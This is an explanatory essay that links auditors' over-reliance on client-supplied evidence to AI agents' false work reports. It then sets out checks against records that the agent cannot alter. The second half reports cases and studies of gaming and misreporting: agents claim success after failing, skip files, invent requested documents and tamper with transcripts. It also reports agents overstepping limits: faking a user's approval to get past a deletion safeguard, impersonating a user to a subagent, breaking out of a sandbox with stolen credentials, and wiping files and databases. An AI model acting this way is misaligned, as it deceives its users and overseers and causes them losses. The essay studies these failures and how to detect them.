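Auditors constantly use lists and reports from the company's own systems, such as a list of unpaid invoices sorted by age. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, AS 1105, an auditor who relies on such a report must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the report is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. ISA 500 has a similar requirement.

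An auditor tests a report's accuracy by tracing a sample of its lines to the supporting documents. That sample can't include anything left out of the report, so to test completeness the auditor must pick documents and check that the report includes them. At Equity Funding, the auditors could have found a problem by adding up the company's list of loans, because the printed total was larger than the sum of the lines.

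Deloitte did not do this kind of test in one of its three deficient audits. The client, which the PCAOB calls Issuer B, sold materials and recorded revenue after subtracting customer discounts. Deloitte had identified a risk of fraud in revenue, but it used the client's own report on one of the discount programmes without testing the report's accuracy or the controls over it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the client's sales before discounts were $100 million and its report showed discounts of $8 million. The auditor subtracts the discounts and gets $92 million, which matches the ledger. If customers were actually entitled to $11 million of discounts, revenue is $3 million too high, but the calculation still matches because the client used the same report to prepare the ledger. Satyam's bank reconciliations had the same flaw. In the discount example, the auditor could have traced some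 of the discounts to customers' contracts and to later payments, which would show what the customers thought they owed.

In another of the three audits, the client recorded some revenue on the date a contract took effect. Deloitte tested some of the controls over this revenue, but none that checked whether the dates were right. If an employee entered 30 December for a contract that began on 2 January, the tested controls could work as designed and the revenue would still be recorded in the wrong year.

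IFIAR's members reported 43 findings in 2025 that auditors had not sufficiently tested management's data or reports, or the controls over them. The figures for the previous four years were 34, 31, 48 and 44, so there is no clear improvement. These are minimum counts, because not every regulator supplies this detail.

The problem may grow as companies automate. CPAB notes that when a business handles its sales with little human intervention, most of the evidence comes from the company's own systems or from a contractor that runs them. The board's French-language announcement of its 2026 interim results, CCRC (2026), again lists auditors' understanding of highly automated processes among its themes.

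Auditors also use their own software to search a company's transactions for unusual entries. In one Canadian audit, the auditor tested only the sales that the software had flagged, leaving about 98% of reported revenue without further testing (CPAB, 2025). Such software might flag a sale with no matching cash or customer debt. But it reads the company's own records, so it could easily miss an invented sale that an employee had entered in the usual way, with a matching debt from an invented customer.

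### Explanations without corroboration

Auditors also rely on management's forecasts. A company must write down an asset that is worth less than the figure in its books, and estimates of an asset's worth usually depend on these forecasts. This area, called impairment, produced more findings than any other in the latest British inspections. The FRC had findings in 49% of the audits where it looked at impairment, most often because auditors had not properly evaluated or challenged the main assumptions.

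In a hypothetical example, a company's books value a factory at £50 million. Managers expect it to bring in £8 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, that income is worth about £53.7 million today, which is more than the book value, so the company writes nothing off. The finance director can give the auditor a plausible reason for every part of the forecast. But if the company's past results were 15% below forecast on average, £6.8 million a year would be more realistic. The factory would then be worth about £45.6 million, and the company should write off £4.4 million. The auditor could discover this by comparing past forecasts with actual results, which is better evidence than another conversation with the finance director.

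Internationally, IFIAR counted 95 findings in 2025 that auditors had not properly assessed whether assumptions were reasonable, including in light of contrary evidence. That was up from 62 the year before and the highest number in five years.

Canadian inspectors found that some auditors had not considered whistleblowers' reports, complaints or reports by short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) as possible signs of fraud. These sources can be wrong or self-interested, but the company doesn't control them. At Equity Funding, a dismissed employee exposed a fraud that auditors had missed for years.

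### Why confirmations seldom appear

Published inspection results contain little about auditors who lose control of their confirmations. In its last three reports on Deloitte's deficient audits, the PCAOB cited its confirmation standard once, in 2024, and the general evidence standard eight times. IFIAR sorts findings on listed companies into 17 themes, and neither cash nor confirmations is one of them.

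The lack of findings about confirmations is weak evidence that auditors now handle them well, because inspectors seem to look at them rarely. Cash is not among the five areas that the PCAOB reviewed most often at Deloitte, the five that CPAB reviewed most often at Canada's largest firms, or the six most common in British inspections.

Inspectors have sensible reasons to spend less time on cash, since a bank balance is normally a plain fact, while valuing something like a factory takes difficult judgement. But Satyam's auditors also treated cash as low risk, and it made up most of the company's supposed assets. Regulators published their findings about the confirmations at Satyam and Peregrine only after those companies' frauds had come to light. In Satyam's case, the SEC also found that staff across the Indian network had routinely let other clients handle confirmations.

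### Outside information that the company passes on

A discount report is the company's own work, and the auditor has to check whether it is accurate. When the treasurer forwards a bank statement, the auditor has to check whether someone at the company changed it, even if the bank's original was correct.

Under paragraph .10A of AS 1105, new for audits of 2026, an auditor who uses electronic information that the company received from outside must find out how it reached the company and what happened to it there. The auditor must then either test whether the information was changed or test the company's controls over it.

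The duty to ask how the information arrived could have helped at Peregrine. An auditor who asked who received the bank's statements would have learned that the whole balance depended on Wasendorf.

Auditors can choose between the two tests, but testing the company's controls may not reveal a changed balance if a senior manager can bypass them, as Wasendorf did. Comparing the company's file with one obtained directly from the bank would reveal the change, so auditors should do this when the balance is large and one person handles the statements. The paragraph also covers only electronic information, so auditors still have to rely on the general rules about reliable evidence for paper documents.

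Inspectors have not yet had a full year of audits to judge under this paragraph. If the PCAOB keeps to its current timetable, it will inspect audits of calendar year 2026 during 2027 and publish the results in 2028.

### Why auditors keep relying too much

The FRC summarises what audit firms say caused their own failures. Firms described teams that copied the previous year's approach, received poor or late information from management, and paid too little attention to areas they considered routine. They also said that teams tended to favour evidence that fitted what they already believed, that teams were too familiar with the client, and that senior staff reviewed the work too late. Canadian firms also cited remote work as a cause. Some British firms have hired psychologists to help.

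These explanations are plausible, but they come from the firms, which have reason to prefer causes that training can fix. The FRC's list does not include the fact that the audited company pays the auditor. A partner who upsets a client may lose the work, so the partner has a reason to accept an explanation that an outsider would question. In Britain, the four largest firms have agreed to separate their audit practices from their other businesses. The FRC says this has improved audits, but companies still pay for their own audits.

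Payment can't be the whole explanation, since clients pay every firm and results differ between firms. In the United States, BDO and Grant Thornton had deficiency rates of about one-third, compared with 8% for the four largest firms. In Canada, the firms that CPAB does not inspect every year had significant findings in 13 of 27 audits. CPAB blamed some of these on lack of experience and weak supervision, which suggests money and skill matter. But a smaller firm may also depend more on each client's fee, so payment could still explain some of the difference.

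Canadian data also allow a rough test of whether auditors go wrong mainly by growing too comfortable with a client. If they do, their first audit of a company should be among their best. In 2025, however, inspectors made significant findings in 33% of the first-year audits they inspected, compared with 20% of later ones, and the gap was wider in 2024. Only about 24 of the inspected audits were first-year audits, and companies that change auditors may be harder to audit. Even so, unfamiliarity with a company seems to be at least as great a problem as too much familiarity.

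Deadlines are another common explanation, and the FRC's list links them to late information from management. If an auditor accepts weaker evidence because a deadline is near, a company that wants to hide something has a reason to provide information late. Wirecard benefited from its own delays in 2017.

Auditors may rely on management's information mainly because they find fraud hard to imagine. An auditor with mostly honest clients can skip a test for years without any bad result, as in Price Waterhouse's Indian network. The small number of corrected accounts in Canada fits this. The auditor then comes to see the test as a formality, although its purpose is to catch the rare company that lies.

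Auditors rightly reply that some reliance on management is unavoidable. The AICPA's committee on Equity Funding also reasonably argued that checking has to stop somewhere. Only managers know what they plan to do with a factory, and in an automated business there may be no outside record of each sale. In such cases the auditor can still test the company's systems, compare old forecasts with results, and admit that the evidence is weaker. But a bank keeps its own record of a company's balance, so the auditor can usually check the balance with the bank instead of relying on the company's copy.

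## AI agents that reported work they had not done

In 2026 a developer asked a browser agent running on Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, to log in to a practice website. The agent typed the username and password and clicked the login button. A "Logout" link appeared, and the agent correctly noted that this meant the login had worked. Then it clicked the link and logged itself out. The "Login" link came back, and the agent's final report cited it as proof that the login had worked.

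After each run, the developer used separate software, rather than the agent's report, to check whether the page showed a "Logout" link. The developer had set this condition in advance and never showed it to the agent. The agent failed this test in 34 of 89 runs, and it reported success in all 34 of those runs.

The developer then ran two other models on four tasks, 160 runs in all. In 91 of them the agent failed and reported success. Five runs hit the step limit, and no agent reported a failure. Agents in this test were therefore about as likely to claim success after failing as after succeeding, so the claim was almost no evidence of success, like a bank statement from the treasurer's files. But when the developer cut off the session halfway through the login task, one of the models admitted the failure in 18 of 20 runs, so agents may report an obvious obstacle more readily than a subtle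 mistake. One person's tests on four small tasks can't show how often agents fail elsewhere, but larger studies have found the same pattern.

False reports come about in at least four ways:

- Misreading: the agent misinterprets what it saw, or trusts information that is wrong or out of date.
- Omission: the agent leaves out that a tool failed or that it did only part of the work.
- Invented evidence: the agent produces a file, figure or quotation with nothing behind it.
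- Apparent concealment: the agent does something that makes a failure or a broken rule harder to find.

One report can involve several of these. The fourth is only "apparent" because records show what an agent did, not whether it meant to deceive anyone. An agent that fails and admits it has reported faithfully. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports, also defines a report as faithful if the agent used a substitute source and clearly disclosed it.

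### Misreading

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents' unfaithful actions by whether they contradict the task's instructions, the history of what the agent has already done, or what the agent can currently see. Clicking a button that isn't on the page, for example, contradicts what the agent can see. The paper separates these actions from ordinary mistakes, such as taking a wrong turn in unfamiliar software, because an agent that acts unfaithfully already has the information it needs.

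In one example, an agent had to message several colleagues about invalid passwords. It wrote to the first and then tried to open a chat with the second, but the click did not work and the first chat stayed on the screen. The agent assumed the second chat had opened and sent the second colleague's details to the first.

The researchers froze situations like this just before the decisive step and asked each model for its next action. A second AI model judged whether the action was faithful to the frozen context, and its judgments agreed with human labels about three-quarters of the time. Among the models that completed the test, between 29% and 44% of actions were unfaithful. Those models are now old, and the researchers deliberately picked situations in which agents tend to make mistakes.

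An agent can also go wrong when it reads a page accurately but the page is false. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduces a test of this called EnvTrustBench. In one scenario, the agent has to find the web address that currently accepts a company's finished reports. The company's registry lists the right address, but according to an old note, that address failed and an earlier one works. The researchers established what was true before the run and always gave the agent a way to check it. The agent fails if it takes the action the false claim suggests.

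The researchers generated 55 cases from 11 scenarios and ran each case five times on 14 combinations of model and agent software. Agents followed the false claim in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83%. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, failed in 55% of its runs, and the worst failed in 96%. The best combination passed every run of one scenario, about whether to go ahead with a database migration. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the agent noticed that a downloaded script would overwrite the decision, and it checked the current records before acting. Equity Funding's auditors did not make this kind of check when they used the bank address the company had given them.

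Sheng and colleagues point out that the 83% is not a real-world failure rate. They used each round's results to shape the next round's cases, which may have made the later cases harder. They also scored what agents did, not what agents reported afterwards. But an agent that has trusted an old note will probably report success, and its log may look orderly, because the report and the log would both reflect the same mistake.

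Agents also present genuine evidence about one thing as evidence about another. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixed some software and reported the live version as "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it covered the previous version, and the new one had not started yet. A bank that confirmed Kangde Xin's balance could have misled an auditor in much the same way, by accurately answering a different question from the one the auditor needed answered.

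### Work left out of the report

A user asked Claude Code to go through each of 80 files, flag any problems and fix what it could. The agent supplied a full report saying that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. This account is second-hand, as Nolan (2026) heard it from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and reported it in the Fortune article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*. A controlled study has since found similar behaviour in every model it tested.

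*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of billing software or a check of a set of mathematical proofs. Each model could process all the text in a job's files at once. A file counted as opened if the record of tool calls showed that the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. By this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

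An AI judge then compared each agent's final report with the list of files it had opened. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have finished. In 27.5% it omitted the gap without making an explicit false claim, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. Grok 4.6 omitted the gap in 66% of its incomplete reviews and claimed to have finished in only 10%. Claude Opus 5 claimed to have finished in 59% of its incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in the rest.

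A report that mentions no gap is weak evidence of a complete review. Agents opened every file in 366 of the 1,140 runs (32%). In another 622 runs, they left files unopened and did not disclose it. If none of the reports on complete reviews mentioned a gap, 988 reports would have mentioned none, and 366 of those (37%) would have come from complete reviews. Reading such a report would therefore have raised a user's confidence that the review was complete only from 32% to 37%.

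An agent's admission of partial work or failure deserves much more trust than its claim of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents built other agents, compared final reports with the recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback the agents received. These records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. In one of the false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both test cases, although the final file differed from every version it had run.

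Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that someone had to look again.

Many agents can hand parts of a task to subagents, which are further copies of a model that report back to the first. In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited this. Requiring it led more runs to cover every file, but in half of the reviews that remained incomplete, the agent still claimed that the review was complete. Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. When it does, the main agent's report is second-hand, like a confirmation from Wirecard's trustee.

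These rates come from long, tedious review jobs. The researchers made the jobs demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Invented evidence

Some agents create the document they were supposed to find. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with an obstacle the researchers had created, such as a broken tool or a missing file. They therefore knew that the agent could not complete the task as requested. A judge model, GPT-5, checked whether the agent's final response mentioned the problem or disclosed where the answer came from.

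The table gives averages across the 11 models.

| Obstacle | Agent did not disclose it | Agent invented the requested file |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't open the attached file | 62.5% | not measured |
| The file lacks the necessary information | 76.4% | not measured |
| The agent can't open the file, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% (and used the similar file) | not measured |
| The agent has no download tool | 72.1% | 22.3% |
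| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% | 45.0% |

The researchers call this behaviour "upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their bosses. They score the agent's final report and the record of its actions separately, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when the report scores 1 and the record scores 0. Despite the name, the definition requires no evidence of intent, so a misreading by the agent could also meet it.

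But the logs often contain more than a misreading. In several, a search returned a line such as "No results found!" and the agent then gave a definite answer, for example a dose of a medicine. In the most serious cases, agents wrote whole medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested filenames and analysed them as if they were downloaded files. Equity Funding's staff similarly wrote files for invented policies.

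The judge counted an invented file as honest if the file or the response contained any hint that the file was artificial. GPT-5 often wrote such files but labelled them, so it scored zero when the document did not exist. But when it had no download tool, it did not report the problem in 72.5% of tasks.

The wording of the task made a large difference. Guo and colleagues tested this with three of the models that had behaved worst:

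- Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, cut unreported failures from between 87.5% and 95% to between 47.5% and 72.5%.
- Asking only for the download, without a second task that depended on it, cut unreported failures by between 2.5 and 20 percentage points. It did not reduce the number of invented files.
- Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual cut undisclosed problems from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%.

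The first result suggests that the test itself caused some of the unreported failures, because an agent that may reply only with one option from a list has no obvious place to mention a broken tool. The version that Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, added a tool whose only purpose was to report failure. When the agent could not open the attached file, the share of unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25%. But when the download tool was missing, the share fell only from 97.5% to 87.5%, so the lack of a place to report the problem can't be the whole explanation.

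### Apparent concealment

Cases where an agent seems to hide something from a check are rarer, and most of the evidence comes from AI companies' own monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an incident from internal use. An agent needed computing power for an experiment and could free some by deleting another job. A safeguard required the user's explicit approval to delete it. The agent quoted the user as approving the deletion, but the user had never written those words.

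In a second incident, a subagent refused to post a code review because the user had not ordered it directly. The main agent then started a new subagent and, posing as the user, told it that the user had written the review. The user had typed only the word "post". An automatic safeguard blocked the attempt. Anthropic found agents getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, always to finish some version of the user's task. It found no long-running strategic deception.

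A larger incident affected the records of what agents had done. During an internal security test at OpenAI in 2026, two models broke out of their isolated environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Nolan, OpenAI said the models were looking for the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined the agents' transcripts and, according to Smyth and colleagues, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300. Agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts had tried out ways of tampering with the transcripts.

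That finding weakens the method most of these studies use. Smyth and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both check the agent's final report against the transcript, which they assume is accurate. This works as long as the agent can't alter the transcript. If it can, the transcript is only more agent-provided evidence, meaning anything an agent writes, selects or can change and then offers as proof. A false entry would make the agent look more honest than it was, so tampering would lead these studies to underestimate false reporting. Neither study mentions signs of tampering in its transcripts.

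### False reports in everyday coding

Most of these tests gave the agent an obstacle or a long, dull job. Yang and colleagues studied everyday work instead, using a random sample of 500 real sessions between developers and coding agents, which yielded 435 usable work reports. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or didn't fully support it. They found at least one such claim in 162 of the reports, or 37%.

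This doesn't mean that 37% of the jobs failed. In another part of the study, one agent reported 14 items on a to-do list when there were 10, although it had created the new items correctly. Other errors mattered more. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the code the user wanted to update had not changed.

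The researchers studied 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They classified 69% as overstated success, 13% as misreported observations, 12% as faulty technical explanations and 8% as evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version. (A claim could fall into more than one group.) The collection excludes false claims that nobody noticed, so it probably overrepresents errors that are easy to spot. For example, a user who sees a program crash will challenge the agent, but may never learn that the agent misread a test.

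Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long repairs raised the average. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions.

Some of the best-known incidents of 2026 involved damage more than false reports. Nolan reports that Matt Shumer, an investor, said an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safety restrictions than normal had deleted almost all the files on his computer. Bruno Lemos, a developer, said the same model had wiped his company's live database. The model later reported that it had run tests that deleted the data by mistake, which was apparently accurate but came too late to prevent the loss.

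### Why an agent might overstate its work

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks. In one example, according to Nolan, the task was to modify code that did not exist. OpenAI blamed similar false claims by an earlier model, o3, on how it had graded the model's work during training. Smyth and colleagues recount that the graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

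Experiments with AI judges make this explanation plausible. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the state of the software they were working in. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, it checked the claims against the apps' databases. Among agents that explicitly signalled when they had finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. AI judges that read the whole record of a run tended to miss these failures. On one set of tasks they took confident wording as a sign of success, and on AppWorld they were swayed by long, complex series of actions. A model trained with a grader that has the same weakness can earn a reward for a convincing report as well as for finished work.

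Another possibility, Smyth and colleagues suggest, is that the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports. Training would then never separate doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on jobs where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming it was done. The researchers tested neither explanation.

The evidence on task difficulty is mixed. METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks, which fits both explanations. But *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents said they were finished after very little exploration. The two findings may be compatible, because METR counted cheating in general, not only false claims of completion.

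Pressure to save money could also contribute. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders used to favour long answers, which made models wordy and expensive. Developers then pushed models to be concise and, when they pushed too far, the models did less than users had asked. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD, analysed nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

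### Are false reports becoming rarer?

Anthropic has published the clearest series of measurements. Its automated classifier flags training episodes only when the model's final report clearly contradicts what the model did. On a set of training tasks that the models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models compared. More recent models had rates between 0.16% and 0.30%. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.18%, about two-thirds lower than for Opus 4.6, but most of the fall came before Mythos 5.1.

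OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview doesn't give a separate rate for false claims of completion, so those may have fallen by more than half or by less.

Anthropic's 0.18% and Yang and colleagues' 37% are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic counted only blatant contradictions, in training tasks of every kind, while Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim in a real work report, including a wrong total. Smyth and colleagues found that 80% of reviews were misleading, counting only runs in which the agent had left something out. A model could improve a lot on Anthropic's measure and barely change on the other two.

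Outside evidence of improvement is weaker. OpenAI reported that it reduced o3's false claims by giving it impossible tasks in training and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in tests by Smyth and colleagues were misleading. More capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic were also no more likely than weaker ones to disclose a gap. An earlier study by Tang and colleagues of real coding sessions, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of agents' misbehaviour, but that share could have grown because other kinds of misbehaviour became rarer.

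Blatant false reports have probably become less common in Anthropic's models, but it is unclear whether users of AI agents in general see fewer of them. Anthropic and OpenAI produced these figures about their own models, so an outsider has to treat them as evidence from the audited party. An independent group could test the trend by running the same hidden tasks on each new model and comparing the model's reports with records that neither the model nor its developer controls.

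## Checking an agent's work against records it cannot write to

Anyone who gives an agent a job can check its report the way an auditor should check a cash balance, by finding out who else has a record and checking with them. For many office tasks this is easier than it was for the auditors, because a payment processor, mail server or code host already keeps the record and software can read it in seconds. The checker still has to pick the right record and make sure the agent can't alter it.

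This section uses an invented example. A shop manager asks an agent to refund $50 to each of 40 customers who bought a faulty kettle. The agent replies that all 40 refunds are complete. It attaches a spreadsheet with the order number, amount and destination account of each refund, and a log of 40 lines, each ending in "success".

### The procedure

1. List the agent's claims separately. "All 40 refunds are complete" contains at least four: the refunds exist, the amounts are right, the money went to the right customers, and the agent issued no other refunds.
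2. Name the system of record for each claim. The processor's ledger is the record of the refunds, and the shop's order database is the record of who bought a kettle.
3. Find out who has write access to each record, meaning the ability to create, change or delete entries.
4. Query the record with separate read-only credentials, at an address the agent did not supply.
5. Reconcile the report with the record in both directions.
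6. Investigate every difference, and treat the agent's explanation as a new claim that needs its own record.

A checker can easily pick the wrong record. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a test of agents on realistic computer tasks, describes an agent that wrote a good briefing but saved the calendar events and notes as files instead of creating them in the user's calendar and notes apps. Anyone who opened the files would have found the right content, but the calendar had no new events.

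The coding agent that passed 225 tests but uploaded its work to the wrong place made a similar mistake. According to Yang and colleagues, it was supposed to update a pull request (a proposal to merge one branch of the code into another) that followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project. Instead, it created a new branch in the main project. The code host's list of recent uploads would have supported the agent's report, and only the pull request's history would have contradicted it.

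Some services already offer read-only credentials. The payment processor Stripe lets account owners create API keys and set each key's permission to none, read or write for each type of data, as described in its guide *Restricted API keys*. Stripe recommends these keys over unrestricted ones, especially for AI agents, and the owner can view a log of the requests made with each key. The manager can give the agent a key for issuing refunds and keep another that can only be used to read them. If only the agent uses its key, the key's request log also distinguishes the agent's refunds from those issued by staff.

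The manager should open the processor's website from a bookmark, not from a link in the agent's report. An agent that can build web pages could imitate the processor's site, just as Wasendorf supplied a false address for his bank.

### From report to ledger, and from ledger to report

The processor's ledger lists 42 refunds issued with the agent's key:

| | In the agent's report | In the ledger | Which check finds the fault |
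|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds | 37 | 37 | |
| Refunds to the wrong account | 2 | 2 | Either |
| Refund never issued | 1 | 0 | Report to ledger |
| Refunds left out of the report | 0 | 3 | Ledger to report |
| Total | 40 | 42 | |

The manager first looks up each line of the spreadsheet in the ledger. Thirty-seven lines match, two list a different account from the one the refund went to, and one has no ledger entry. This check can't find the other three refunds in the ledger, because they aren't in the spreadsheet. To find those, the manager has to look up each of the ledger's 42 entries in the spreadsheet.

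A random sample of ten lines from the spreadsheet would have about a 59% chance of including at least one of the three faulty ones, but no sample of any size would include a refund omitted from the spreadsheet.

Comparing totals is no substitute for checking each refund. The report adds up to $2,000 and the ledger to $2,100, which suggests a problem with two refunds when six need attention. If the agent had left out one refund instead of three, the totals would have been equal.

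For the same reason, auditors looking for unrecorded sales have to start from the original documents, but some take their samples from the company's accounting reports instead. The accountancy body ACCA lists this as a common deficiency in its reviews of audit firms.

The manager also has to match each ledger entry to a different line of the report. Otherwise, if the agent refunded a customer twice but reported only one refund, both entries would seem to match the same line.

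The manager can spot the two wrong accounts only because the spreadsheet lists the right ones. If the agent had put the wrong account numbers in the spreadsheet too, the spreadsheet would match the ledger, much as Satyam's books matched its forged bank statements. The manager should therefore also compare the ledger with the shop's own customer records.

Suppose the agent says the missing refund is delayed. A delayed refund should still have a pending entry in the ledger, and there isn't one. The agent also says a supervisor approved the three extra refunds, so the manager asks the supervisor directly. Finally, it says the two customers had changed their bank details. The customer database may show the change, but if the agent can edit that database, the manager should ask the customers, using contact details recorded before the job began.

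### What each source can prove

| Source | Who can write to it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | The agent | What the agent claims |
| Transcript | The software that runs the agent, and the agent too if it can reach the file | Which tools the agent called and what they returned |
| Log written by the agent | The agent | Little more than the final message |
| Tests written by the agent | The agent | That the work passes checks the agent chose, if someone else runs them |
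| Tests run on a protected server | Whoever maintains the server | That the submitted work passes those checks |
| Code host's history | Anyone allowed to upload, often including the agent | Which code reached which branch |
| Payment ledger | The processor; the agent can add a refund only by issuing one | That the processor accepted a refund, for how much and to which account |
| Recipient's own account | The recipient's bank | That the money arrived |

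The transcript, the log and the agent's own tests can help the manager find out what went wrong. But the agent's log shows "success" for the refund that never happened. That line would have appeared with or without the refund, so it is almost no evidence that the refund was made (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

Even the payment ledger does not confirm that the customer received the money. In Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses*, "Refunded" means that Stripe has started the refund, which should reach the customer in five to ten business days. Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments* says that the status of a refund by bank transfer becomes "succeeded" when Stripe expects the money to arrive, and changes again if the customer's bank sends it back, which can happen if the account is closed. The manager should therefore query the ledger again about two weeks later, because some of the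 37 correct refunds may have failed by then.

### Platform logs and signed receipts

The software that runs an agent can record every tool call in a log as it happens. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of agents in real use, separates this log from the agent's plan and final report, both of which the agent wrote. In the refund example, a complete log would contain 42 successful refund requests, including the three that the agent left out.

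A complete log can also show that something did not happen. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checker that looks for a claimed action in the log entries cited for it, but searches all the recorded calls before accepting a claim that an action did not happen. Checking the claim that the agent issued no other refunds requires this full search.

The log is useful only if the agent can't edit it, and agents have tampered with transcripts. A US government security control, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*, keeps audit records on a physically different system from the one under audit, so someone who breaks into the audited system doesn't automatically gain control of its records.

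A signed receipt protects a single entry. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a design in which the model requests a tool call and the surrounding software runs it. The software then creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't access, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened.

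This protects against the model but not against the company that runs it, because the company holds the key. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving the request sign instead. In the refund example, the payment processor would sign a receipt for each refund, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and add it to a public log designed to reveal any later change. The owner would then search the log for receipts linked to the agent's access token. Creating a receipt was fast, taking about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time in Figuera's tests.

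Figuera acknowledges other obstacles. The log's operator could return ten valid receipts and withhold ten more, and the owner would not notice. A service could conspire with the company running the agent. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. Services also have little reason to sign receipts, so the scheme had no adopters as of Figuera's May 2026 draft.

A simpler version has worked on a small scale. In *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?*, a developer describes how 78 agents tried to find and use a tool on a company's website, which signed each successful response. The developer checked that each signature was valid, that its time fell within the right round of the experiment, and that no other agent had submitted the same one. All 53 successes in the final count passed. One came with an inaccurate request log, which listed a single request for a task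 that needed at least two, but the signed response showed that the success was real.

The receipts caught fewer fabrications than the developer had expected, because most agents that failed admitted it. The receipts also couldn't help with false negatives. In one round, five of eight agents reported that the site didn't have the tool, but it was at an address they had not tried.

### Before-and-after snapshots

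A checker can also copy the relevant records before the agent starts and again when it finishes, and list what changed. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for 224 tasks in copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. It sorts the changes into entries added, deleted or modified. The agent passes only if every required change is there and every other change is one the task's author chose to ignore, such as an automatic timestamp.

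This method starts from the ledger and checks the report against it. In the refund example, the snapshots would differ by 42 refunds when the manager had approved 40. The rule would fail the job even if the agent never wrote a report.

Snapshots miss anything the agent undoes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) that a change and its reversal leave no net difference, while an event log contains both. An agent could replace a customer's email address, send a message to the new address and then restore the old one. In a live business, other people also change records while the agent works, so the checker needs the event log to tell who made each change.

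### Grading agents by the final state

Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare agents, already grade the state an agent leaves behind. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final business records with a target in 507 cases. It lets the agent reach the target by any route, but rejects duplicate tickets and refunds to ineligible customers.

The alternative is to have an AI model read the transcript, which has worked badly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. The study tested five judge models with several sets of instructions. Given one such false success and one real one, even the best combination of model and instructions would rank the false one as more suspicious no more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

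The same study offers some evidence that independent checks prevent false reports as well as catch them. In airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failures came with a false claim of success. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. The telecom tasks differed in other ways, so the check may not fully explain the difference.

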